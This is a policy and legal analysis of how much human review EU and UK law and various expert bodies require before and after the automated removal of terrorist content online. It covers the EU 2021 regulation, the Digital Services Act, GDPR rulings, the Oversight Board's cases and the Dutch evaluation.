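van der Vegt, Gill and colleagues (2019), in *Shedding Light on Terrorist and Extremist Content Removal*, advised the major platforms to develop hybrid systems, which combine people and software. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published the paper. Three of its authors studied security and crime at University College London, and the fourth was Stuart Macdonald, a law professor at Swansea.

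Macdonald later wrote the report on AI tools with Ashley Mattheis, who studies extremist culture online, and David Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. They wrote it for Tech Against Terrorism Europe, an EU-funded project that helps small companies comply with the 2021 EU regulation. Because the two papers share an author, their agreement on hybrid systems is weaker evidence than if they had been written independently.

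Macdonald and colleagues argue from what the EU definition requires. Whoever applies it to a post may have to work out all of the following:

1. what the poster intended, for instance whether they meant to incite or recruit;
2. what the group is for, if the post invites people to join one;
3. what aim lies behind the act that the post encourages or explains;
4. whether the poster's purpose was education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism.

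All four are questions about purposes, and the researchers think people are better than algorithms at answering them. They add that a classifier trained on old examples may still treat a town's name as evidence against a post after the armed group that held the town has left.

They also cite internal Facebook documents, leaked in 2021, according to which 77% of the Arabic-language content the company had removed for promoting terrorism had been removed incorrectly. That error rate is far higher than any that YouTube's appeals suggest. The figure is second-hand and covers one language at one company at one time, so it can't be taken as the error rate for removals in general. But it came from inside the company, which had no reason to exaggerate its own mistakes. It also suggests that those removals mostly affected people who had broken no rule.

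The researchers conclude that effective moderation cannot be fully automated, and they call "human-in-the-loop" practice the highest standard for terrorist content. Their use of the phrase covers much more than human review before removal. It includes people who label training examples, add items to a hash database, review what classifiers flag, or hear appeals. They also describe how Facebook's software automatically removed posts with very high scores, without asking the company to stop. A platform that deletes matched copies with no prior human review could therefore meet their standard if people had judged the originals and other people heard the appeals.

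Their formal recommendations focus more on moderators' working conditions than on their powers. They include minimum standards for companies that employ moderators, and AI tools that protect moderators from the worst material. Software could blur parts of an image, or answer questions about it so that the moderator never has to look. This is humane, and knowing that a video shows a beheading may be enough to judge it. But it is risky for a borderline post, because a moderator who relies on the software's description can't notice the description's errors.

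Both papers recommend that humans hear appeals. Van der Vegt and colleagues ask companies to promote their appeal procedures and give users as full an explanation as possible. Macdonald and colleagues adopt a stricter standard from the Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics drew up. Under these principles, the reviewer should have taken no part in the original decision, know the language and culture, and consider any further information from the user.

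In 2019, van der Vegt and colleagues recommended that GIFCT's hash database include more borderline content, which fits badly with the other recommendations. Borderline content is where a decision about one copy is least likely to be right for every other copy. If companies followed this advice and deleted matches automatically, they would be automating the decisions that most need a person. The advice would be sound if companies instead sent matching posts to a reviewer.

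### The Oversight Board, from image banks to language models

The Oversight Board's members include lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians from many countries. Meta finances the board through a trust. The board decides on individual posts and also makes general recommendations. Meta must answer these recommendations but may reject them, as it did when the board asked for comparable figures on classifiers' accuracy.

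In 2022, Meta's Oversight Board considered a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to one of Meta's image banks, which work like hash databases, and software then removed copies under the rules on dangerous organisations. Other reviewers sided with 98% of the 215 users who appealed, but nobody connected the appeals with the bank, and Meta left the cartoon there until the board took up the case. The board recommended that Meta reassess any banked item when many users appeal its removal and most of them win.

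One of the most useful recommendations from these bodies is that a successful appeal should also trigger a check of the bank. An ordinary appeal restores only the post of the user who appealed. With the check, a few users' successful appeals can also protect everyone who doesn't appeal, including the archive owner who is in prison.

The other case came from the first weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when Meta had lowered the thresholds of its classifiers. Its software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, without human review at either stage. The board warned that automated moderation with too little human oversight could wrongly remove speech of great public interest during a crisis. Meta removed the video under its rules on graphic violence, not those on terrorism, but the same software settings and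 shortage of reviewers would affect enforcement of both.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use advanced AI models to enforce its rules. The Oversight Board gave this a qualified welcome, summarised in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It hoped that language models would reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages with little training data. They could also find violations on a scale classifiers and reviewers cannot reach, and spare reviewers some psychological harm.

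The board was concerned that such models are biased, make things up and still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It also doubted whether they could be trusted in a crisis. It asked for independent oversight of the system during the transition and enough data to judge how well the models perform, but its welcome was not conditional on a person approving each removal.

The hoped-for improvement in explanations would partly address the complaint by the Council of Europe's committee that nobody could give reasons for a semi-automated removal. A language model can always supply a reason, but its justification can be fluent and still have little to do with how it reached its answer, so a user who rebuts the explanation may not have addressed the cause of the removal.

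On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board announced research for a report that will guide all companies using language models in moderation. It invited comments on topics including how such systems should route posts to human reviewers, how appeals should work and how to audit the models. At the time, it still treated the human reviewer's role as an open question. The board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may know more than outside researchers, but they can't check its conclusions against the same evidence.

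### Does anyone want a person to decide every removal?

In its 2023 guidance, Tech Against Terrorism came closest to calling for prior human review of every item, but it said only that human review is "usually necessary" before a final decision on flagged content. FRA's remark about thorough human review applies to whatever automated tools detect, but FRA did not specify that the review must come before removal.

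Strong statements about automated decisions tend to be followed by milder recommendations. ARTICLE 19's *Submission to UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression* claims a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects the person. Read literally, this would rule out automated removal in many cases. The submission then explains that in practice people should have a right to challenge such decisions, which means human review after the decision is made.

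The usual reason for not requiring a person to decide on every removal is the volume of content. Macdonald and colleagues point out that users upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so staff cannot inspect it all. This is a decisive argument against having people search for terrorist content by hand, but a much weaker one against having them decide whether to remove what software has found, which is a tiny part of what users post.

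Facebook removed about 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 930,000 hours, or the work of roughly 520 full-time reviewers. Reviewers would also have to check items that the software had flagged wrongly. If only one flag in three was right, Facebook would need about 1,600 reviewers, compared with the 15,000 moderators that Macdonald and colleagues say it has. Hard cases would take longer than a minute, and the reviewers would be expensive, but the company could afford them.

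Extending the practice to all harmful content would be far harder. According to FRA, platforms reported to an EU database more than 10 billion decisions to restrict content of every kind in the first half of 2025, and more than half were fully automated. If people made those automated decisions instead, at a minute each, they would need over 80 million hours, or six months' work for more than 90,000 reviewers.

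Sudden peaks in terrorist content are a bigger obstacle to human review than its total volume. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in 24 hours. Reviewing each copy for a minute would have taken more than 3,000 people an eight-hour shift, even though there was hardly any doubt about the video. During the review, either the copies would have stayed up or users would have had to wait for their posts to appear. The other obstacle is a shortage of reviewers who know the right dialect, which hiring cannot fix quickly.

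### What the bodies do about speed

FRA found that interviewees in every group, including those most worried about free expression, accepted fast removal of attack footage and manifestos. Some doubted that everything else covered by the definition of terrorist content was equally urgent.

The officials' behaviour supports that doubt. Some told FRA that a delay of up to 24 hours was acceptable even for a removal order. Outside experts said that authorities sometimes collect items and send a batch of orders together, so a platform has one hour to act on material that the authority may have held for much longer. If the authority could wait before ordering removal, the removal could probably also wait for a platform to raise an objection. FRA's proposal to allow objections would do little harm in such cases, and the Commission could exclude live attacks from it.

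The Council of Europe's committee answered the demand for speed mainly with the principle that efficiency alone should not dictate the use of algorithms. This is reasonable but gives platforms no help when they must act at short notice. The counter-terrorism researchers are more practical. They accept that acting quickly requires automation, and rely on reviewers and appeals to limit the damage it does.

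Tech Against Terrorism runs a service that tries to combine speed with prior human review. Its staff look for terrorist content, a specialist verifies each item, and the service then alerts the platform, which can act at once. According to Macdonald and colleagues, the service verified more than 49,000 web addresses between November 2020 and November 2023, and over 80% of its alerts led to removal. For a small platform with no terrorism expert, this is probably better than buying a classifier whose training data it can't inspect. But the service verified about 45 addresses a day, whereas Facebook alone was removing some 150,000 items a day in 2022.

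Most of the bodies rely on later human review to reconcile speed with accuracy. This works only if somebody reviews the removal soon and is willing to reverse it. FRA's interviewees reported that some platforms keep an appeal in the queue for a limited time, such as 48 hours, and then close it without restoring the post. They also said that platforms may block an entire account over a terrorism violation, and the user may then be unable to reach the appeal form. One interviewee described a better version, in which a platform removed everything its tools flagged during events such as protests and had people review all of it without users having to complain. This review could take up to 24 hours, however, and a protest may well be over by then.

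The bodies agree most on auditing and on telling users why a post was removed, neither of which slows a removal. They disagree on whether anyone should be able to stop a removal before it happens. FRA would allow this for official orders. The researchers want reviewers to be able to stop removals for much of what classifiers flag, and the Oversight Board has left the question open for language models.

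| Body | Person before removal | Person after removal | Oversight of the system | Answer to the demand for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe expert committee, 2018 | Not required; may only rubber-stamp | Redress for people harmed | Audits and certification | Efficiency alone should not decide; no general monitoring |
| Committee of Ministers, 2018 | Where appropriate; timing left open | Where appropriate; timing left open | Companies assess the effect on human rights | No informal pressure on platforms |
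| UN rapporteurs, 2018 | Not required, but no filters that decide before upload | A meaningful challenge to being listed | Rigorous audits | Reject the fastest method |
| FRA, 2026 | For official orders: checks by the authority, objection by the platform | Reasons for every user; effective complaints | Authorities monitor specific measures | Let platforms object before they remove |
| van der Vegt and colleagues, 2019 | Part of a hybrid system | Appeals with full explanations | Transparent appeal procedures | Share more hashes, including borderline items |
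| Macdonald and colleagues | For most items that classifiers flag | Appeal to a new, qualified reviewer | Audits and access to data | Automate, with people in supporting roles |
| Oversight Board, 2022 to 2026 | Open question for language models | Appeals that also correct image banks | Independent oversight and performance data | Use language models for scale, with safeguards |

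## What does the law require a person to do?

Neither EU nor British law requires a person to decide before a platform removes terrorist content on its own initiative, though both involve people at other points. In the EU, a public authority must give reasons for every removal order. Platforms that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content must have human oversight of their technical tools, and all but small platforms must have qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. The first draft of the 2021 EU regulation would have pushed platforms much harder towards automation, but it had a clearer rule about when people should check what the software does.

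### From the 2018 proposal to the 2021 regulation

The law, as the European Commission proposed it on 12 September 2018, would have required every platform to take "proactive measures" against terrorist content where appropriate. Once a single removal order against a platform became final, because an appeal had failed or the deadline to appeal had passed, the platform would also have had to report on how it was detecting such content and keeping removed items from returning. If the authority found these measures insufficient and three months of talks failed, it could have imposed its own. The Commission added that these decisions might exceptionally depart from the EU's ban on general monitoring, so an authority could perhaps have made a site check every upload against a list of known propaganda.

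Civil society groups fiercely criticised the proposal, according to eucrim's *Regulation addressing the dissemination of terrorist content passed*. Two EU bodies, FRA and the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2019), published their objections on the same day in February 2019, as EDRi's *FRA and EDPS* (2019) records. The EDPS monitors privacy in the EU's institutions and advises on new laws.

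On 17 April 2019 the European Parliament voted to make proactive measures optional, to forbid authorities from imposing automated tools, and to delete the article on referrals. In *EU Parliament deletes the worst threats to freedom of expression* (2019), the campaign group EDRi credited suggestions from FRA, the UN rapporteurs and others. The member states' governments, however, wanted authorities to be free to decide which measures a platform should take. The compromise, *Regulation (EU) 2021/784 on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online* (2021), requires platforms exposed to such content to act but lets them choose the measures.

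The table compares the main requests with the two texts. Most came from FRA. The one about a risk assessment came from the EDPS, and many critics opposed general monitoring.

| Request | 2018 proposal | 2021 EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out general monitoring | Exceptional departures from the ban possible | No general monitoring, and no duty to use automated tools |
| Cover only public posts | Covered anything available to "third parties" | Covers only what is available to the public |
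| Exempt journalism, research and art in the articles themselves | Mentioned only in a recital | Exempt under Article 1(3) |
| Have a judge issue each order or review it within 24 hours | No | No |
| Allow 24 hours unless the threat is imminent | One hour | One hour, but normally 12 hours' warning before a platform's first order |
| Let the platform's home country review foreign orders | No | Its authority can cancel an order; its courts cannot hear a challenge to the order itself |
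| Draw a clear line between referrals and orders | No | No; the article on referrals is gone, but authorities may still send them |
| Make platforms publish a risk assessment before taking measures | No | No; exposed platforms report to the authority |

The critics got much of what they wanted on what the law covers and on filtering, but little on speed and the role of judges. They also won smaller improvements. For example, the final text includes two EDPS suggestions, digital signatures on orders and an official list of the authorities that may issue them, so that a platform can quickly tell a real order from a fake one.

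The final regulation weakened the safeguard of human oversight in one important respect. Article 9 of the proposal would have required platforms using automated tools to provide human oversight and verification where appropriate and, in any event, wherever someone had to assess the context in detail to know whether an item was terrorist content. The Commission had used almost the same words in its recommendation of March 2018. Parliament wanted human oversight of whether each decision to remove was appropriate, particularly with regard to freedom of expression. The final regulation contains neither version. Article 5(3) is broader in one way, because it applies to every technical measure that an exposed platform takes under the regulation, but it no longer singles out the cases where context matters, such as the archive's copy of the execution video, for which a person is most useful.

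### What the one-hour order asks of officials and platforms

In practice, a person assesses the item and writes the reasons that a removal order must contain, but no article requires a person to make the assessment or a second person to confirm it. Each member state chooses its own authority, which may be a court, a regulator or the police. The authority must work objectively and take no instructions from any other body. This gives some protection against a minister who wants a video removed because it is embarrassing, but it does not make a police unit as independent as a court.

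The platform does not have to assess the item. FRA warned in 2019 that the one-hour deadline could lead platforms to automate the processing of orders. The recitals allow this by letting a platform's contact point process orders by "technical or personal means". A platform would comply with Article 3 if it used a script that reads the web address in an authenticated order and deletes the post. The EDPS thought the deadline could leave platforms, especially small and medium-sized ones, no chance to check an order meaningfully. It also pointed out that the Commission had produced no evidence that an hour was feasible.

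If an order contains manifest errors or too little information to carry out, the hour does not start until the authority has clarified it. If a technical or operational problem that is not the platform's fault prevents removal, the hour starts once the platform has overcome it. A disagreement about whether a video is journalism is probably not a manifest error, because the platform can still carry out the order.

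The penalties also favour removal. A platform that systematically or persistently misses the one-hour deadline faces fines of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. States must also penalise platforms that neglect human oversight or complaints, but the regulation sets no comparable fine for this. Under a recital, states should ensure that penalties do not encourage platforms to remove lawful material. That seems hard to do while the largest fine is for removing material too slowly.

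Suppose a French authority orders a platform based in Ireland to remove the news channel's report on the execution. The platform removes it within the hour. The channel asks for the reasons and, once it receives them, has 48 hours to ask the Irish authority to scrutinise the order. The Irish authority then has 72 hours to decide whether the order seriously or manifestly infringes the regulation or fundamental rights. If both use all their time, the channel gets a decision five days after learning the reasons. If the authority finds an infringement, the order lapses, and the platform must immediately restore the report unless it breaks the platform's own rules.

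For reasons of public security, the authority that issues a removal order can forbid the platform to tell the user about the removal for six weeks, and can extend the ban by another six. This makes sense when the user is a suspect under investigation, but a journalist mistaken for one could wait twelve weeks to find out why a report disappeared. If the authority is in the platform's own country, the user has no second authority to ask and has to go to court or use another remedy under national law.

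### Human oversight at exposed platforms

Article 5 applies only after an authority has formally decided that a platform is exposed to terrorist content, for instance because it received two or more final removal orders in the previous 12 months. The platform must then take specific measures, such as adding staff, giving users better reporting tools, or using software that finds and removes terrorist content. It must report to the authority within three months and every year after that. If the authority finds the measures inadequate, it can demand better ones, but the platform still chooses the type.

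If the measures are technical, the platform must provide "appropriate and effective safeguards, in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing material that is not terrorist content. This is more naturally read as a duty to employ people who can find and correct the software's mistakes, with some freedom about when they do it, than as a duty to check every item before it is removed. Checking every item would be the surest way to avoid wrongful removals, but the recitals call for human oversight and verification only "where appropriate", and tell authorities to examine whether the platform has the capacity for it. A platform would have a good argument that it complied if it checked a large random sample of removals every day, restored what it had wrongly removed and adjusted its thresholds, but not if its only safeguard was an engineer watching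 a dashboard.

Under Article 5(8), authorities cannot make a platform monitor everything its users post, look generally for signs of illegal activity, or use automated tools, though the platform may choose to use such tools. This choice makes little difference to a large video site, which has no other realistic way of finding new propaganda among millions of uploads. A small forum benefits more because it could satisfy an authority with volunteer moderators and a reporting button.

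The safeguard in Article 5(3) also does not cover filters that a platform adopts before an exposure decision. FRA found that the prospect of such a decision may lead platforms to remove more lawful material in the hope of avoiding one. If a site buys an aggressive filter for this reason, the filter is not a specific measure under Article 5, so the duty of human oversight does not apply to it. The duty would apply if the site bought the same filter after the decision. The Commission's report on how the regulation was working, in an extract from EU Monitor, confirms that specific measures require a prior exposure decision, and that platforms were acting against terrorist content under their own terms and conditions anyway.

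### Referrals with an order behind them

The Commission's draft had a separate article on referrals. It would have required the authority to explain why it considered an item terrorist content, and the platform to assess the item as a matter of priority. Users could have complained if the platform then removed the item. FRA objected that the Commission had not justified the mechanism and that referrals blurred who was responsible for judging the item. It wanted clear rules on when authorities should refer an item and when they should order its removal.

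Parliament got the draft's article on referrals deleted, but authorities can still use referrals. A recital describes them as effective and swift, and leaves the final decision to the platform. The deletion did, however, remove the safeguards for users that the draft had attached to referrals. Article 10 lets users complain about removals under specific measures, but not about removals after a referral. Other EU law now fills some of that gap.

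A platform that receives a referral today knows that the authority can follow it with a removal order. *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), published by the Dutch justice ministry's research centre (WODC), reports that many member states issue an order only when a referral has not worked. A platform that refuses a referral may therefore receive an order with a one-hour deadline, and two final orders within a year can lead to an exposure decision, with its annual reports and possible penalties. A platform that complies loses only one user's post. Even if its moderators think there is a 30% chance that the post is lawful journalism, they have little commercial reason to check.

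This pressure probably affects small companies most, because they lack lawyers and defer to the authorities more readily. A large platform that receives thousands of referrals a year is better able to reject some. Even so, a referral backed by an order is less voluntary than one was in 2015, when Europol had no such order to fall back on. Nobody has measured the difference, and platforms were already removing most of what Europol referred to them in 2015.

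A user's legal options depend heavily on whether an official orders a removal or only refers the post to the platform. The user can challenge an order in the courts of the official's country. If the platform removes the post after a referral, the platform has made the decision under its own rules, and the official has formally only passed on information. The official who first judged the post to be terrorist content is then the hardest person for the user to hold responsible.

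The Netherlands does not use referrals for terrorist content. WODC recommends examining whether it should, because referrals are quicker and less burdensome and give platforms more time to respond. Opponents told the evaluators that referrals would weaken legal safeguards and shift decisions from public authorities to private companies. A reasonable compromise would be for authorities to tell the user about each referral and give reasons, as they must for an order, though this would make referrals somewhat slower and so less attractive.

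### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 10 of the 2021 EU regulation requires platforms to examine complaints about removals under specific measures, restore what they should not have removed, and answer within two weeks, giving reasons if they reject the complaint. The article does not require a person to do any of this.

The Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's general law on online platforms, goes further. Users can complain to a platform free of charge for at least six months after it removes a post, whether the platform considered the post illegal or a breach of its own rules. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Software can still sort the complaints and suggest an answer, and "supervision" may require less than a full new review by a person.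 But a platform breaks the law if software removes a post and software alone then rejects the complaint. FRA's finding that some complaint systems may run without effective human oversight suggests that some platforms are breaking the law.

Article 20(6) does not apply to a first removal, but the same act requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means to find the post or decide on it. The platform's terms must also explain its use of algorithms and human review, and it must apply its rules diligently, objectively and with regard to users' fundamental rights. A platform that automatically deleted all footage of an armed group, including news reports, might break that last duty, but the breach would come from the bad results and not from the lack of a human decision.

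The ban on purely automated complaint decisions also does not apply to small companies, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Europol has sent many of its referrals to companies of this size. Someone whose video is removed from a small file-sharing site after a referral may have no right under either law to have a person consider their complaint.

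Very large platforms have to publish how many people they employ on moderation and how accurate their automated tools are, for each official language of the EU. Arabic is not an official EU language, so these figures could show how well a platform moderates Slovenian or Maltese without covering the language in which many of the known mistakes with terrorist content have happened.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

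Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to a right to have a human make the initial decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

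In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts, and a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lose their protection whenever one company calculated the score and another formally made the decision.

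The same reasoning applies to moderation. If a classifier scores a post at 0.98 and a contractor with a few seconds per item approves the removal of nearly everything above 0.95, the score largely determines the outcome. The judgment supports the view that a nominal reviewer does not turn an automated decision into a human one. It does not settle the point for platforms, though, because the court was worried about a gap in protection between two separate companies. A platform usually runs both the classifier and the review, so it would be answerable for the whole process anyway.

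Whether Article 22 applies to a first removal depends mainly on how much the removal affects the user. Losing one post out of hundreds will often be too minor. The article probably would apply to the loss of an account with ten years of war footage, or of a journalist's main channel, and a label of terrorism makes the effect worse. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court applied the article to the social network X, which had automatically made a user's account harder to find after he posted about an EU proposal on child abuse material. The court considered his use of the account for work.

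Even where Article 22 applies, it often leads to human review only after a post is removed. A platform could argue that automated moderation is necessary for its contract with users because it could not run the service otherwise. If a court agreed, users would have the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision, but all of this can happen after the removal. Article 22 could therefore be a way to get a person to review the most serious removals beforehand, such as closing an account. For ordinary posts, it adds fairly little to the right to complain.

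### Rulings that pull both ways

Two judgments of the Court of Justice mark out how much automation EU law can demand of a platform. Neither concerned terrorism.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), the Austrian courts had found a Facebook user's comment insulting a politician unlawful. The Court of Justice held that a national court could order Facebook to remove identical copies of the comment, whoever posted them. It could also order the removal of equivalent versions, which conveyed essentially the same message in slightly different words, as long as Facebook did not have to assess them independently. The company could then rely on automated search tools. The court did not consider this general monitoring because the platform was looking for something specific that a judge had already found illegal.

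The *Glawischnig-Piesczek* judgment gives hash matching a respectable legal basis, because a person assesses the content once and software applies that decision to identical copies. But the court's confidence in treating identical copies alike is harder to share when the purpose of a post matters. A newspaper that quotes the insult in a report on the case has posted the same words, just as the news channel has posted the same footage. Also, a court had already ruled on the original content in that case, whereas a member company decides whether content belongs in GIFCT's database.

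By contrast, *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) limits the automated filtering that the law can require. Poland challenged a rule in the EU's copyright directive that made large sharing sites liable for users' uploads unless they did their best to block works identified by the owners. The court accepted that this effectively required automated filtering, and that filtering before publication restricts freedom of expression. It upheld the rule only because the directive included safeguards. A filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate that freedom, and platforms could not be required to block material if they would have to assess it independently to know that it was unlawful. The directive also guarantees human review when users complain about a removal.

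Together, the judgments allow the law to require automation only where no fresh assessment is needed. Much of the definition of terrorist content does need one, because someone has to determine the true purpose of a post before applying the exemptions in Article 1(3). A law that made platforms block every copy of an execution video at upload, with no exception for reporting, would be highly vulnerable to legal challenge. Copyright law has the same problem with parody and quotation, and it is a little odd that EU legislators required human review of complaints in the copyright rules but not in Article 10 on terrorist content.

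Both rulings concern what the law may require. They do much less to stop a platform from voluntarily blocking all copies of the video, and most removals are voluntary.

The French Constitutional Council was stricter about deadlines when it struck down parts of the Avia law in June 2020. It objected to the one-hour rule for terrorist material because the rule relied entirely on the administration's own assessment. An appeal would not have suspended the order, and an hour was too short for a platform to get a decision from a judge before it had to comply. A single failure to comply could have meant a year in prison and a fine of €250,000. The council rejected the 24-hour rule for hateful posts because platforms would have had to judge every notice they received, however many there were and however difficult the law, with a penalty for the first mistake. It concluded that platforms would remove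 whatever users reported.

Much of the first objection also applies to the EU's one-hour order. An official decides, the platform complies, and a judge reviews the order only afterwards, if at all. Yet in August 2022 the council upheld the French law that put the EU regulation into effect. That law lets platforms and users challenge an order in an administrative court, which must rule within 72 hours. The EU order must also include reasons, and the heaviest fines apply only to platforms that repeatedly fail to comply. These are improvements, but a judge still cannot rule before the removal, which was the council's complaint in 2020.

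### Britain's accuracy standards

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 puts more weight on the quality of the tools. It defines "terrorism content" as content that amounts to one of a list of British terrorism offences, so its scope differs from the EU definition. Platforms must assess the risk that such content appears on their services and remove it swiftly once they know about it.

The act lets human moderators or software decide whether a post is illegal, and does not prefer one to the other. A platform should treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that all the elements of an offence are present, including the poster's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. What counts as reasonable depends partly on whether human moderators, automated systems or both made the judgement. Requiring software to infer a state of mind is ambitious, but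 the test at least prevents a platform from ignoring an obvious defence, such as a caption that makes clear the post is a news report.

Ofcom, the regulator, can go further and issue a technology notice, which the EU regulation would not allow. The notice can require a platform to use a particular kind of accredited technology to find and remove terrorism content that users have posted publicly, or to prevent users from encountering it. Ofcom must first consider whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, including its effect on free expression. The platform may comply by using the technology alone or alongside human moderators, so British law can impose automated removal with no person involved in the decision.

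The main protection is that Ofcom, or someone it appoints, must accredit a tool as meeting minimum standards of accuracy, which the government approves and publishes. In December 2024 Ofcom consulted on how to set these standards and proposed to audit evidence from the tools' developers, possibly adding independent tests. An overall accuracy figure, like the Home Office's for its 2018 classifier, would be little help in judging how many flags are wrong. A useful standard would set a minimum share of correct flags under realistic conditions and require tests on war reporting and archive footage as well as on random videos.

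In its ordinary codes of practice, which platforms can follow to meet their duties, Ofcom has preferred to have people check some of the software's work. Its first code, in force since March 2025, recommends that platforms use hash matching to detect child sexual abuse images and have human moderators review an appropriate proportion of the matches, with more review for less accurate tools. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorism content, with final decisions to follow in 2026. Reviewing a proportion of matches works well for abuse images because a correct match is almost always illegal. For terrorism content, a sample would show how often the tool confuses two videos, but reviewers would also need to look at who posted the videos and why to find out how often it removes lawful copies of correctly matched ones.

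### What the official evaluations found

The Dutch evaluation of 28 July 2026 is the most detailed public account of how one country's officials apply the EU regulation. The consultancy Ecorys carried it out for WODC, using documents, 28 interviews, workshops and comparisons with Germany, Ireland and Sweden. The Dutch authority, the ATKM, is an independent regulator that deals with terrorist content and child sexual abuse material. It does not prosecute anyone.

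The ATKM works almost entirely by hand, with specialist staff looking for terrorist content without automated detection tools. In principle, several reviewers then assess each item, taking its context and freedom of expression into account. About three quarters of what they flag never leads to an order, either because it is extreme but not clearly terrorist content, or because it is gone before they are ready to issue one. The ATKM issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, roughly a fifth of all those in the EU. Platforms carried out almost all of the ATKM's orders within the hour, and it imposed no fines.

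So careful human judgement before an official order is clearly feasible, at least at this scale. If each order covered one item, the reviewers flagged perhaps 1,300 items in two years, or around 13 a week. But the content stays online while the ATKM completes its legal assessment and asks the police whether an order would disrupt an investigation. The platform's one hour to remove an item comes at the end of this much longer process, which supports FRA's proposal to let platforms object before they remove it.

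The evaluators found no sign that the ATKM systematically removed lawful content. This is encouraging but not conclusive, as they acknowledge, because nobody had lodged an objection or appeal and no court had examined how the ATKM applies the definition. Users may have accepted the orders because the orders were right, but they may also have been unaware of them or reluctant to draw a counter-terrorism authority's attention by complaining.

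The ATKM had issued no exposure decisions either, because it lacked a clear framework for when to use them and how to judge the measures that follow. The Dutch experience therefore provides no evidence about whether the human oversight in Article 5(3) works. The evaluators call the lack of exposure decisions a missed opportunity and want the ATKM to start issuing them. They also advise it to make automated detection a strategic priority, so that it can find more material and keep looking outside office hours. They recommend automating the search but not the assessment, and advise the government to pay for more reviewers. Without more reviewers, if software found ten times as many items, the small team would have a tenth of the time to assess each one.

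It was unclear whether the law had reduced the amount of terrorist content online or improved security, because nobody had measured how much there was beforehand, and material moves between platforms and into private channels that the law does not cover.

The Commission missed the 7 June 2024 deadline that Article 23 set for its own evaluation. In February 2026, about 20 months later, it was still promising to conclude the work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026). To prepare for the evaluation, the Commission paid for an outside study by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, together with Ecorys and two other firms. Ecorys also wrote the Dutch evaluation, so agreement between the two studies should count for less than agreement between studies by separate teams.

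Article 23 requires the Commission to examine the regulation's safeguards and lists the most important ones: scrutiny of foreign orders, protection of stored data, transparency, remedies, complaints and information for users. The list does not include the human oversight of automated tools required by Article 5(3).

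## Do human reviewers really decide?

Human reviewers often don't decide. Software alone made over half of the more than 10 billion decisions that platforms reported to the EU's database in the first half of 2025, according to FRA. A person may have been involved in the rest, but that can mean only approving the software's suggestion within seconds. The figure covers all kinds of content, and the share for terrorist content is hard to find.

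### What reaches a person

Software usually controls the reviewers' queue. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*. Reviewers therefore don't see posts that the software deleted on its own or classified as harmless, unless a user reports the post or appeals the deletion.

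The 2021 EU regulation requires platforms to publish reports on how they handle terrorist content, which ought to contain the missing share. FRA found that many of these reports don't even show how much a platform removed as terrorist content, because they use broader headings such as "public security" or "violent content". They also give no breakdown by language or region. Some platforms show the reports only to their own users. One expert told FRA that companies present the numbers this way intentionally and "hide behind the global average".

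The overall automated share is a poor substitute for a figure on terrorist content, because most moderation has nothing to do with terrorism. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 10.7 million labels that Bluesky, which publishes its moderation log, attached to posts in 2025. Roughly nine in ten were for pornography, other sexual material or nudity. The study used the delay between a post and its label as a sign of whether a person had been involved. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for the "porn" label, which is clearly applied by software, and 8.4 days for the "rude" label. Delay is an indirect measure, since a post may also wait days for someone to report it. But if the large platforms have a similar mix, a high automated share may mostly reflect pornography and spam, and the share for terrorist content could be much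 lower.

Platform staff told FRA that a person generally assesses suspected terrorist content before it is removed, except for copies that match a known hash, which the software removes automatically. People who had worked in moderation described more exceptions. They said a post can also be removed without review if a classifier detects something it rates as clear enough, such as a headless body in an image. Most of these interviews took place before the companies' latest cuts to their review teams.

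### Ten to twenty seconds

A frontline reviewer has about 10 to 20 seconds to decide whether a flagged item is terrorist content, according to FRA's interviewees. That may be enough to recognise an execution video with a group's logo in the corner, but not to watch a three-minute speech, let alone find out whether the account belongs to a war crimes archive.

Many frontline reviewers work for outside contractors, which set quotas for how many items they must process and limit how many they may refer to the platform's own experts. One interviewee described a limit of one case an hour. At 15 seconds an item, a reviewer processes 240 items an hour. If only one in 20 is doubtful, the reviewer can refer one of the 12 doubtful items and has to guess on the other 11.

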